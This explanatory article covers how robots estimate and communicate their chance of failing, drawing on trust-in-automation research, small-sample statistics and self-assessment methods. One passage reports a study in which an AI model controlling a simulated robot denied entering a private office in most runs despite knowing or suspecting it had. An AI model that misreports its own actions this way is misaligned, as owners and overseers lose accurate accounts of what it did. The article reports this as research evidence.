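# Communicating a robot's performance uncertainty to its users: predictability as a component of reliability

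## What reliability and predictability mean for someone who depends on a robot

In robotics, performance uncertainty is doubt about whether a robot will succeed at a task it is about to attempt. A robot can estimate this uncertainty, for example as a probability of success, and communicate it to people nearby through words, numbers, lights or movements. Research on the subject draws on robotics, where engineers develop the estimates, and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Since the 1980s, human factors researchers have studied why pilots and plant operators rely too heavily on some automation and refuse to use other automation that works well. Both fields are relevant to a person who depends on a robot and has to decide, task by task, what to leave to it.

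Two households might each have a robot that clears the table and puts the dishes away. Both robots drop one object in ten, so they would look identical on a specification sheet. The first drops all wet glassware, which makes up a tenth of the load, and nothing else. The second drops plates, cups and pans, wet or dry, in no pattern its owner can find.

The first owner carries the wet glasses by hand and leaves the rest to the robot. The second owner can't do the same, because there is no way to tell which objects the robot will drop. Suppose carrying an object takes a minute and dealing with a dropped one takes twenty. Per hundred objects, the first owner spends ten minutes carrying wet glasses and breaks nothing. The second spends two hundred minutes cleaning up if the robot carries everything, but only a hundred minutes doing all the carrying by hand, so a robot that succeeds nine times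 in ten is worse than no robot. If dealing with a drop takes only six minutes, the second robot becomes worth having, though it still leaves its owner six times as much work as the first. If the objects are towels, which take less time to pick up off the floor than to carry, knowing the pattern has no value because nobody would act on it.

The pattern also helps only an owner who has noticed it and can spot wet glass before the robot reaches for it. The second robot's failures may well have a cause, perhaps a worn gripper pad or a faint slip that only its force sensors register. Failures that look random to the owner may follow a regular pattern in the robot's own data. If that robot flashed a light before most of its bad grasps, its owner would be nearly as well off as the first robot's owner.

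### Three meanings of predictability

People mean at least three things when they call a robot "predictable". Someone sharing a kitchen with a moving arm wants to know where the arm will go next. Someone deciding whether to buy the robot wants to know its success rate, the share of attempts that succeed over the long run. Someone about to hand the robot a wine glass wants to know whether this attempt will succeed. This third sense is called predictability of performance, which is how well a person can tell in advance whether a given attempt will succeed.

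A robot can have predictable movements, a known success rate or predictable failures without having the others. A robot whose failures follow no pattern might take the same path to the cupboard on every trip, and its maker might print a 90 per cent success rate on the box, but its owner still couldn't tell which cup it was about to drop. Another robot might swing its arm in ways that startle the family, yet fail only when handling wet glass.

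Predictability of performance does, however, affect how well an owner can judge the success rate. The owner who knows that the robot drops wet glass can look at the next load and predict the result. After a dinner party, with forty wet wine glasses among a hundred objects, the robot will manage sixty. The owner whose robot fails without a pattern can only count drops, and has to count for a long time to get a good estimate. In *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue similarly that drivers' experience should be measured by the number of distinct situations they have met, and not by distance alone. Someone who has only used the system on wide motorway curves is still inexperienced, however many times the car has held its lane there. This is good advice where failures depend on the situation, but it is very little help to the owner of a robot whose failures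 have no pattern.

### Trust and reliance

Most research on the human side of this problem takes its terms from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve the person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, the act of leaving all or part of a task to the system. They separate the two because reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a tired owner may leave the glasses to a robot they do not trust.

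People over-rely on a system when they leave more to it than its performance in a given situation warrants, and under-rely on it when they leave less. Handing the first robot a wet glass is over-reliance, and carrying a dry plate past it by hand is under-reliance, although its success rate over the whole load is 90 per cent in both cases. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse", and "disuse" became the usual word for neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned while the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

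Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which describes how finely trust changes when capability changes. Resolution is poor when a large range of capability produces only a small range of trust. The wet-glass robot shows why both properties are necessary. It almost always fails with wet glass and almost always succeeds with everything else. An owner who has missed this pattern and expects a nine-in-ten chance of success with every object is right on average but wrong about each object. With the patternless robot, the same estimate is the best anyone can make. A person's trust can therefore be only as fine-grained as the information that reaches them, however attentive they are.

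Lee and See also distinguish trust by its specificity. With high functional specificity, a person's trust reflects what particular functions or modes of the machine can do. With high temporal specificity, it follows moment-to-moment changes, including changes in the surroundings that affect the machine's capability. A useful warning from a robot would have to produce something close to this, lowering the user's trust for the next thirty seconds without reducing their trust in the machine generally.

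More trust is therefore not always better. Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) give a method for interpreting trust questionnaires that treats the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust and places the desirable range at moderate to high. But any fixed range describes trust in the system as a whole. The first owner should trust the robot almost completely with dry plates and hardly at all with wet glass, and an average of the two would hide the difference that makes that owner's trust good.

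### Predictability, dependability and faith

An older account, from the study of couples, gives predictability a different role. In *Trust in close relationships* (1985), Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust begins with predictability, the consistency of a partner's particular acts. It then moves on to dependability, a judgement about the partner's character, and ends in faith, a confidence that goes beyond the available evidence. A partner who always phones when late is predictable. Someone who concludes from this and much else that the partner is considerate is judging them dependable. Someone with faith is convinced that the partner would stay through an illness neither has yet faced.

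The evidence for the order of these stages was weak from the start. The study surveyed established couples, and their answers were consistent with three distinct dimensions, but it did not observe people moving from one to the next. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, a forty-year retrospective, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary, and adds that research on how trust develops remains scarce.

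In 1994, Muir applied the sequence to machines. She defined predictability as the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation, dependability as the extent to which an operator can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith as the expectation that it will perform in future situations for which there is no evidence yet. She expected trust to grow in that order. She and Moray tested this in an experiment reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Six male engineering students ran a simulated milk pasteuriser and rated their trust as they gained experience. They could control the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The best predictor of their overall trust was faith at first, then dependability, and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected.

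Machines might plausibly differ from spouses here. People usually watch a stranger before trusting them, but according to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024), they commonly assume that a machine works perfectly until they see it fail. An error destroys that faith, although the machine can regain some trust by performing well. On this account, a new owner hands the robot a first wine glass before seeing how it performs, and if the robot drops it, the owner loses that faith as well as the glass.

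The finding has not replicated well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the pasteuriser and ran the experiment twice, with twelve students each time. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at nearly every stage, and faith was the best only once, at the end of training in the second run. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, likewise found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, found that dependability was the best predictor at the beginning, followed by predictability and faith, which supports neither the original order nor the reverse. These reports come from one overlapping group of researchers and use one simulated plant, so they weaken the 1996 result without firmly establishing an alternative.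 With samples of six and twelve, it would be unwise to base a robot's introduction to its owner on any particular sequence.

The distinction between the stages is more useful than their order. Judging one act, judging the machine and betting on situations nobody has seen are different tasks, and a person can be well placed to do one and badly placed to do another. Rempel has since added a distinction that fits the two kitchens closely. He now reserves "distrust" for confidence that things will go badly, and separates it from truly low trust, where "you simply don't know" what to expect. In that sense, which differs from Lee and See's, the first owner rightly distrusts the robot with wet glass. The second owner is closer to not knowing what the robot will do with each object.

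### Beside reliability or part of it

Researchers use these terms less consistently than one would expect from the definitions. Lee and See list reliability and predictability side by side as two characteristics of a machine's performance. Their table of earlier theories calls Rempel's first stage "reliability", while Rempel's own retrospective uses that word for the second stage. Two other ways of relating the concepts are more deliberate and have larger consequences.

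Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, treat predictability separately from reliability. In their survey of what affects trust, "reliability" typically refers to a constant error rate, such as the share of targets a system misclassifies. They observe that faults people know about beforehand do not necessarily lower trust, and suggest that knowing about them removes some of the uncertainty, and so some of the risk, of using the machine. They infer that predictability may matter as much as reliability, or more.

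Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put predictability inside reliability. They write about AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as changing a booking or editing code, and they take their scheme from safety practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making. Reliability in this scheme has four parts:

- **Consistency:** the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
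- **Robustness:** performance declines gradually, without sudden collapse, when conditions depart from the normal.
- **Predictability:** the system can detect when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** the consequences stay within bounds when it does fail.

They argue for the wider concept because, as in the two kitchens, a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often at random. They also claim that people are better off with a system whose failures they can foresee, even if another system fails less often but without warning, which is too strong as a general rule. In the kitchen, a foreseen failure takes a minute of carrying and an unforeseen one takes twenty minutes of clearing up, so the robot with the known pattern is better only if it fails less than twenty times as often as the other. The owner of a patternless robot that dropped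 one object in a thousand would spend two minutes per hundred objects dealing with failures, compared with ten for the wet-glass robot. Where a failure could injure someone, an unforeseen failure is worse than a foreseen one by a much larger factor, so the claim is much easier to accept.

Whether predictability counts as part of reliability affects what a maker can fairly claim. If they are separate properties, the two kitchen robots are equally reliable, and a buyer must ask separately about the pattern of failures. If predictability is part of reliability, the robot whose failures follow no pattern is less reliable, and a 90 per cent success rate alone does not justify calling it reliable. The definition also affects how to interpret experiments. A study that varies "reliability" by changing a constant error rate tests the effect of the success rate, and provides little evidence about robots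 that succeed equally often but differ in how predictably they fail.

The wider concept of reliability has a drawback. Someone will average the properties it includes, and a robot could then earn a respectable reliability score while giving no hint of its coming failures. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a similar reason, because an average can hide rare disasters, and they accept that other divisions are possible. The wider concept still seems better for a person who has to depend on the robot. Reliability then means how dependably a system does its task, and "success rate" can be used for the narrower quantity. An example from Rabanser and colleagues supports this choice. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, but still be unacceptable when it acts alone.

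The two schemes also differ in whether predictability depends on the user's knowledge or the system's confidence estimates. For Lewis and colleagues, a system is predictable when its user knows about its faults in advance. Rabanser and colleagues want predictability to help users decide whether to act, check or hand a task on, but they assess the system's own confidence. The wet-glass robot could fail their test by reporting the same 90 per cent confidence for every object, even if its owner foresaw each drop. An accurate internal estimate before every grasp could let the patternless robot pass, but that wouldn't help its owner unless the robot reported the estimate.

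## Why unpredictable failures defeat a user's estimate of reliability

An owner who cannot foresee a robot's next failure can judge its reliability only from its record, which is short at first. Suppose the kitchen robot whose failures follow no pattern has handled twenty objects and dropped two. The owner's best single estimate of its success rate is 90 per cent, but luck plays a large part in any run of twenty. A robot with a true success rate of 75 per cent would do at least this well about one time in eleven.

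### What twenty attempts can show

Statisticians express this doubt as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate for about 95 of every 100 records to which someone applies it. One method that works tolerably well with short records is the Wilson interval. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n attempts, and z is 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

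For 18 successes in 20, this gives a range of about 70 to 97 per cent. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the upper limit at an impossible 103 per cent.) The range narrows slowly as the record grows:

| Record | Observed success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 360 of 400 | 90% | 87% to 93% |

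These ranges are wide enough to affect the owner's decision. If carrying an object by hand takes one minute and dealing with a drop takes six, the robot saves time only if it drops fewer than one object in six, or about 17 per cent. After twenty objects the drop rate could be anywhere from 3 to 30 per cent, so the owner can't tell whether the robot is worth having. After a hundred objects the upper limit is still slightly above the break-even point. The owner needs a few hundred objects to be able to tell, and by then has cleaned up dozens of drops.

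A robot with a perfect record may still fail often. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of twenty successes in a row is p²⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.86, so twenty successes in twenty attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14 per cent. For longer perfect records, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. It therefore takes about 300 attempts without a failure to show that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts, and about 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in a thousand. Users won't collect that many attempts on a task such as handling their own wine glasses.

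Comparing two robots takes even longer. A user would need more than 400 attempts with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 90 per cent and a 95 per cent success rate, using the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

### Why a real record is worth less

All these calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that results are independent of one another. Both conditions hold for a robot that fails purely at random, which makes it the easiest case to analyze statistically, but they hold for few real robots.

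Consider again the robot that drops only wet glass, which makes up a tenth of the load. About one owner in eight would see no wet glass among the first twenty objects and would think the robot flawless. If an owner did see two wet glasses, and the robot dropped both and nothing else, that would be strong evidence of a pattern, since two random drops would land on exactly those two objects only once in 190 times. But this holds only for an owner who already suspected wet glass. Someone who looks for a pattern afterwards can nearly always find something the two dropped objects have in common, such as their colour, weight or the shelf they were going to.

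Hidden causes also make a record less informative by making failures cluster. If the gripper pad works badly on humid days, for example, twenty grasps on one afternoon mostly reflect the pad's condition that afternoon. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each batch and ρ is the correlation between results in the same batch. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty attempts in four batches of five give about as much information as nine independent attempts.

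*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a recent example of success varying with the task. In this benchmark, general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, kept whatever notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scored episodes.

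Treating those hundred episodes as alike gives an interval of about 51 to 70 per cent, but Astra's success varied greatly by task. It succeeded in all forty episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart beside a conveyor, and walking to a goal, which every model did every time. It failed all ten laundry episodes, and no model finished with a single item in the washing machine. Astra's other 21 successes came from fifty episodes of chess, shelving a box, loading a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. At most five of those 21 came from the dishwasher, because all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes.

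Users could not work out any of this from the figure of 61 per cent, which is far too high for help with the washing and far too low for fitting a part. The scores for single tasks are much more useful but less precise, because each rests on only ten episodes. Even ten successes in ten are compatible with a failure rate of about 26 per cent.

Even a score for one task applies only to the combination of hardware and software that was tested. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. An owner who has seen a model do well with one kind of controller has therefore learned little about how it will perform with another.

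### When the success rate moves

A software update can make even a good record of a robot's performance obsolete. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a two-armed robot, using 16 tasks with thirty attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, the average success rate rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts at one of the tasks, unfolding a T-shirt, which would ordinarily justify estimating their success rate at below about 2 per cent. That estimate was sound for the models XDOF had tested, but it did not apply to the new model, which succeeded at the task.

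Robots in general have been changing at a similar pace. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over one year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Improvements also make an owner's old estimate wrong, which leads to under-reliance. A higher average does not guarantee that a robot improved at every task, since an update that helps with cups could make it worse with pans.

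An owner can deal with change by discarding old results, but the estimate from the remaining results is less precise. Suppose a robot has succeeded with 180 of its first 200 objects, and an update then lowers its success rate to 70 per cent. After another twenty objects, with fourteen successes, its lifetime success rate is still 88 per cent. An owner who counts only from the update gets the correct figure of 70 per cent, but with an interval from 48 to 85 per cent. The owner must also know when the robot changed, and a gradual change, such as a gripper pad wearing out, has no clear point from which to start counting.

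### Failures nobody counts

The owner's record is also wrong if some failures go unnoticed. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable plastic bottle in the bin. In one version, the arm threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. Of the people who saw that video, 42 per cent considered it a success. If an owner missed failures at that rate, a robot that failed one time in five would appear to fail only about one time in nine. Seeing more attempts would make the owner more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

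People may also notice that something is wrong and blame themselves. In an experiment from *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), people solved shape puzzles with a robot that sometimes put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged. One participant said the error "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong".

A user who asks a robot what happened depends on it to answer accurately. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures and warn that the figures are not real-world rates. Still, the result shows that a robot's account can leave out events its owner needs to count.

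### How people judge from a few attempts

People do not usually calculate intervals, so the sums above serve only as a standard for comparison. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) made the comparison directly in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins. It sorted 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them correctly. Each student pressed a button when they felt they understood how accurate the arm was, and its accuracy then rose, fell or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they were confident of the new level, then reported the direction of the change.

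The students typically said they were confident after seeing five to seven objects. They were right 67 per cent of the time when accuracy had changed by 50 percentage points, 48 per cent of the time when it had changed by 25 points, and 36 per cent of the time when it had not changed. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, so the students did barely better than chance when accuracy had not changed.

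Furuya and colleagues conclude that people do worse than simple counting. By their calculation, when accuracy rises from 50 to 75 per cent, anyone who reports a rise after seeing at least four successes in six will be right 83 per cent of the time, whereas the students were right 50 per cent of the time. But someone using this rule would also report a rise 34 per cent of the time when accuracy had stayed at 50 per cent. In two of the three conditions without a change, the students were right more often than the researchers' benchmark predicts.

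The experiment shows that people stop looking too soon. Even someone who knew that the old accuracy was 50 per cent would need about 23 observations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 75 per cent, if they accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Six objects are too few, however carefully a person reasons about them. Students who watched for longer were right more often. They stopped too soon even though they could see the robot's every success and failure and had nothing else to do.

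Stopping early matters most when one of the few attempts fails. How far a failure should lower a person's estimate depends on how much evidence the estimate was based on. If an owner believes the success rate is 90 per cent on evidence equivalent to ten attempts, one more failure should lower the estimate to nine in eleven, or 82 per cent. With evidence equivalent to a hundred attempts, it should lower the estimate only to 89 per cent. It is therefore reasonable for a new user, who has little evidence, to react strongly to a failure.

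In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), people recruited online had limited time to get out of a simulated office maze and could choose to follow a guide robot. After the robot had guided them badly once, 53 per cent reported less trust in it, as did 50 per cent in a version framed as an emergency. Reported trust was closely associated with the choice to use the robot. Losing trust was justified here because the robot always performed the same way in the second round as in the first. Real robots are not guaranteed to be this consistent, so the same reaction could lead someone to abandon a good one.

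### Betting on the robot

People lose nothing by misreporting how much they trust a robot, so Violette and colleagues had participants bet money. Each of the 326 participants started with $10 and, before each video, bet $2 on either the robot's success or a fair coin. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers made the rating negative for bets on the coin and called the resulting score perceived reliability. It ranges from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

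The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. Perceived reliability fell by an average of 3.40 points after the robot failed to grip the bottle, 2.46 after it froze, 1.68 after it put a marker pen in a mug, and 0.67 after it threw away a stapler. It rose slightly after the thermos video, which many people took for a success.

The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak. The planned test across the five failures gave a p-value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correction for multiple tests, above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. In their abstract, they state without qualification that mistakes about the object or the goal are less damaging than slips and freezes, but they are more careful in their results section. This order still looks sensible, since a robot that smoothly picks up the wrong thing has shown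 that it can pick things up.

The effect of success was much clearer. Videos that contained a success raised perceived reliability by 1.12 points on average, whether or not a failure came first, while videos of failure alone lowered it by 1.64. Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95 per cent of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. For those who had seen a failure, the record was now two successes in three, which fits any success rate from about 21 to 94 per cent. Betting on the robot was still the right choice, since it only had to do better than a coin toss, but the confidence is harder to justify. People who had seen a failure without an immediate success still scored lower at the end, at 3.88 against 4.58 for the rest.

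However, the bet compares the robot only with a coin. It shows whether someone thinks the robot will succeed more than half the time, and the confidence rating shows only roughly how much more. These measures can't show whether people can tell a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 95 per cent, which is the sort of difference that matters when deciding whether to hand the robot a wine glass. The participants were also watching videos of an arm that, unknown to them, a person was controlling remotely.

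### When the failures come

Two people can see a robot fail the same number of times and trust it to different degrees, depending on when the failures happened. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had people operate a robot whose autonomous mode became unreliable at different points in a session. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, how often and when they switched between autonomous and manual control, and how they rated their own performance.

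Lewis and colleagues describe a task that involved steering through a course of boxes whose labels gave directions, where the robot's errors were made to look like misread codes. They report that trust at the end of a run fell most when the robot was unreliable in the middle or last part. Later experiments, one of which also tested confidence feedback from the robot, collected trust ratings during the run and found that early and late failures both strongly affected trust.

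Users can reasonably give more weight to recent failures if a robot's success rate can change, because its latest attempts are then the best guide to the next one. This weighting is a mistake if the rate is steady, but a user who has seen only a few failures has no good way of knowing whether it is. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a survey at the end of a run comes sooner after a late failure than after an early one.

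Desai and colleagues also found that people's trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. If that holds elsewhere, a trust rating is a poor substitute for an estimate of the robot's success rate, because it partly reflects how well people think they themselves did.

### Constant, varying and expected faults

People seem to adjust to faults that stay the same. Lewis and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which trust in a faulty system reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the faults continued. In the pasteuriser studies that Muir and Moray published in 1996, faults of varying size reduced trust more than large constant ones did. Distrust also spread to other functions of the same subsystem, but not to independent subsystems.

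An operator can allow for a pump that always delivers a fifth too little, but not for one whose error keeps changing. This does not establish that people mind unpredictability more than error, because varying the size of a fault is different from making it hard to tell which attempt will fail. The finding also comes from the same paper as the result about early faith in machines, which later studies failed to repeat. Constant reliability also tends to make people monitor a system less closely.

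Knowing about faults in advance is closer to predictability of performance. Lewis and colleagues argue that faults known in advance need not reduce trust, which they attribute to lower risk, drawing on Riley (1994) and Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). Risk did matter in Riley's work, where people whose trust had fallen took longer to return to the automation when the stakes were high.

Another explanation is that an owner who already expects one drop in ten attempts has little reason to revise that estimate after the next drop. If so, trust that stays stable after an expected fault is well calibrated. But stable trust could equally mean that the warning had no effect on users, or that it led them to excuse faults that should have worried them. Trust ratings alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A study would also have to check whether forewarned users relied on the system less in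 situations where it was going to fail.

### Repeated failures of one type

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether a robot that keeps failing in the same way loses less trust than one that fails in several ways. Their 54 participants each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or not closing its gripper enough to pick a piece up. Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each type once.

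The sequence of failures had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.36). Average trust dropped from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, and from then on the two groups did not differ reliably. The sequence also had no significant overall effect on how intelligent the robot seemed. The groups differed only after the second failure, when people who had seen two types of failure rated the robot as less intelligent (z = −1.97; the usual threshold is ±1.96). The difference was gone after the third failure (p = 0.84).

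According to the abstract, repeated failures of one type led to smaller reductions in both trust and perceived intelligence. The data do not support this for trust. For perceived intelligence, only one of the four comparisons between the groups supports it, and that one barely reached statistical significance. If the sequence of failures had no effect, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result nearly a fifth of the time.

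The sequence may still matter. One group had only 18 people, six for each type of failure, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It was also a weak test of predictability, because participants who had seen the gripper fail twice knew how the robot was likely to fail next but had little basis for predicting when.

Whether the robot acknowledged its failure mattered far more. When it misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it more if it admitted that something might have gone wrong than if it carried on silently. A full explanation with a correction was not reliably better than the vague admission. Acknowledgement made no significant difference when the robot froze, which participants considered the mildest failure. An admission comes too late to help the user decide whether to hand over that piece, but it lets them count the failure.

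### How much the evidence can bear

The statistical claims are the most certain. Nobody can use a record of twenty attempts to tell a good robot from a mediocre one. A success rate measured on one mix of tasks may not hold for another, and more attempts don't correct for failures that the observer systematically misses.

Reasonable evidence supports the claim that people make up their minds after only a handful of attempts, though the best measurement comes from twenty students and one simple sorting task. The evidence is weakest for the claim that unpredictability itself reduces trust in a robot. The experiments varied the size, timing or type of faults, or what people knew beforehand, but none compared two robots with the same success rate that differed only in how well a user could predict which attempts would fail. The two kitchen robots would make a good experiment, particularly if the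 researchers recorded which objects people handed over as well as how much they said they trusted each robot.

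## How a robot estimates its chance of failing, and how the estimate is scored

When a robot drops things in no visible pattern, its owner can only count the drops. The robot has more information, including force readings from its gripper, camera images, the plan it is about to carry out and a log of earlier attempts. If any of these differ between successful and failed attempts, software can use the difference to estimate the chance of failure.

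### Before, during and after a task

In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues define proficiency as how likely a robot is to accomplish a task, and to what extent, within a time limit, over a given range of conditions and relative to some standard. An estimate that leaves out the time limit or the conditions can mislead. A robot might have a 95 per cent chance of putting the dishes away eventually, but only a 60 per cent chance of doing it before the guests arrive.

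Norton and colleagues also divide self-assessment by timing. An estimate made before the task predicts performance, so it can help a person decide whether to give the robot the task. An estimate made during the task lets the robot change its plan or someone step in. An assessment made afterwards can inform later attempts.

As a task progresses, the robot usually gains information, but people can do less with it. Before grasping a wine glass, for example, the robot has only seen it. Halfway through the lift, the force sensor may have registered a slip, but the glass is already in the air. If the robot drops the glass, an accurate report can still help the owner count the robot's failures.

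Some assessment methods produce a number that tends to rise when failure is more likely but isn't a probability. The size of that number means nothing until someone compares it with actual results.

### Where the estimate comes from

A robot can estimate its chance of failing from the accuracy of its sensors. Suppose a grasp works if the gripper closes within one centimetre of a glass's centre, and the camera's position errors follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is half a centimetre, about 95 per cent of grasps will be close enough. In dim light the standard deviation might double, and the figure would fall to 68 per cent. The calculation works only if the robot has the right figure for its own errors. With clear glass it may not, because a depth camera may measure the distance to the shelf behind the glass and return readings that are consistent but wrong.

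Another approach is to solve the same problem several times with slightly different models and check whether the answers agree. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method makes small changes to a trained network's parameters and measures how much the proposed movements differ. It needs no recordings of failures, which can be expensive and dangerous to collect and may not include the failures a robot has later.

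A simpler version draws several movements from one unchanged network, but this takes extra time. In *SAFE* (2025), which tests ways of detecting failures in these models, one network took about 1.5 times as long to generate ten movements as to generate one, and another took 2.2 times as long.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of success than disagreement is of failure, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model choose a robot's next action 20 times, with different examples in the prompt each time. In some scenarios, it never chose the correct action.

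A robot can also compare its present situation with earlier ones. The neural network that turns images into movements computes lists of numbers along the way, called internal features. Software can measure how far the current list is from those stored during past attempts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this distance with a check on whether successive plans agree on the few movements where they overlap. The main objection to relying on distance is that an unfamiliar task may be easy. A robot might warn its owner about every mug in a new set, even if it could lift them all.

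A robot with a model of its surroundings can estimate its chance of failing by simulating its plan many times. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) did this in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* for a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of obstacles, debris and craters. The vehicle gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost one for each move, and lost 100 for falling into a crater, which also ended the task. Debris made it slip into a random neighbouring square.

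Before each task, the software simulated the plan 100 times. It compared the points in runs that ended above a threshold with the points in runs that ended below it, weighting each result by how often it occurred. It then converted the comparison into a score from −1 to +1 and reported one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". The score also depends on how many points each outcome gains or loses, so it is not a probability of success. The printed formula cannot give a negative score at the study's threshold of zero, so it probably contains an error.

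Simulation can provide many more attempts than a human observer could watch. A computer could run 10,000 simulated grasps overnight and measure the simulated robot's success rate to within a percentage point. But if the model gives wet glass the same friction as dry glass, running more grasps will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

Engineers can train a failure detector without an explicit model of the robot's surroundings. They record many attempts, label each a success or a failure, and train a small network to tell them apart. The detector in *SAFE* computes a failure score from the robot's internal features at every step. When the researchers plotted the features of one vision-language-action model on ten tasks, failing attempts at different tasks fell in the same region. This gives some reason to hope that a detector will work on tasks it wasn't trained on.

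### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

A single score doesn't show why a robot is likely to fail. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence separately assesses five parts, or factors, of the robot's decision-making. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) showed how to compute one of these factors, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives a much fuller account. The 2024 paper concentrates on robots that plan with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of where each action leads, and the rewards.

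| Factor | What it assesses | Possible cause of a low value in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the robot has translated the request into the right goal | "Clear the table" may or may not include the candles |
| Model and data validity | Whether observations match what the robot's model predicts | Glasses slip more than the model predicts |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning method's shortcuts suit the task | The planner stopped after comparing only a few routes |
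| Expected outcome | Whether the likely results meet the user's standard | The shelf is so narrow that even the best plan often fails |
| Past experience | How the robot has done on similar tasks | It dropped several glasses last week |

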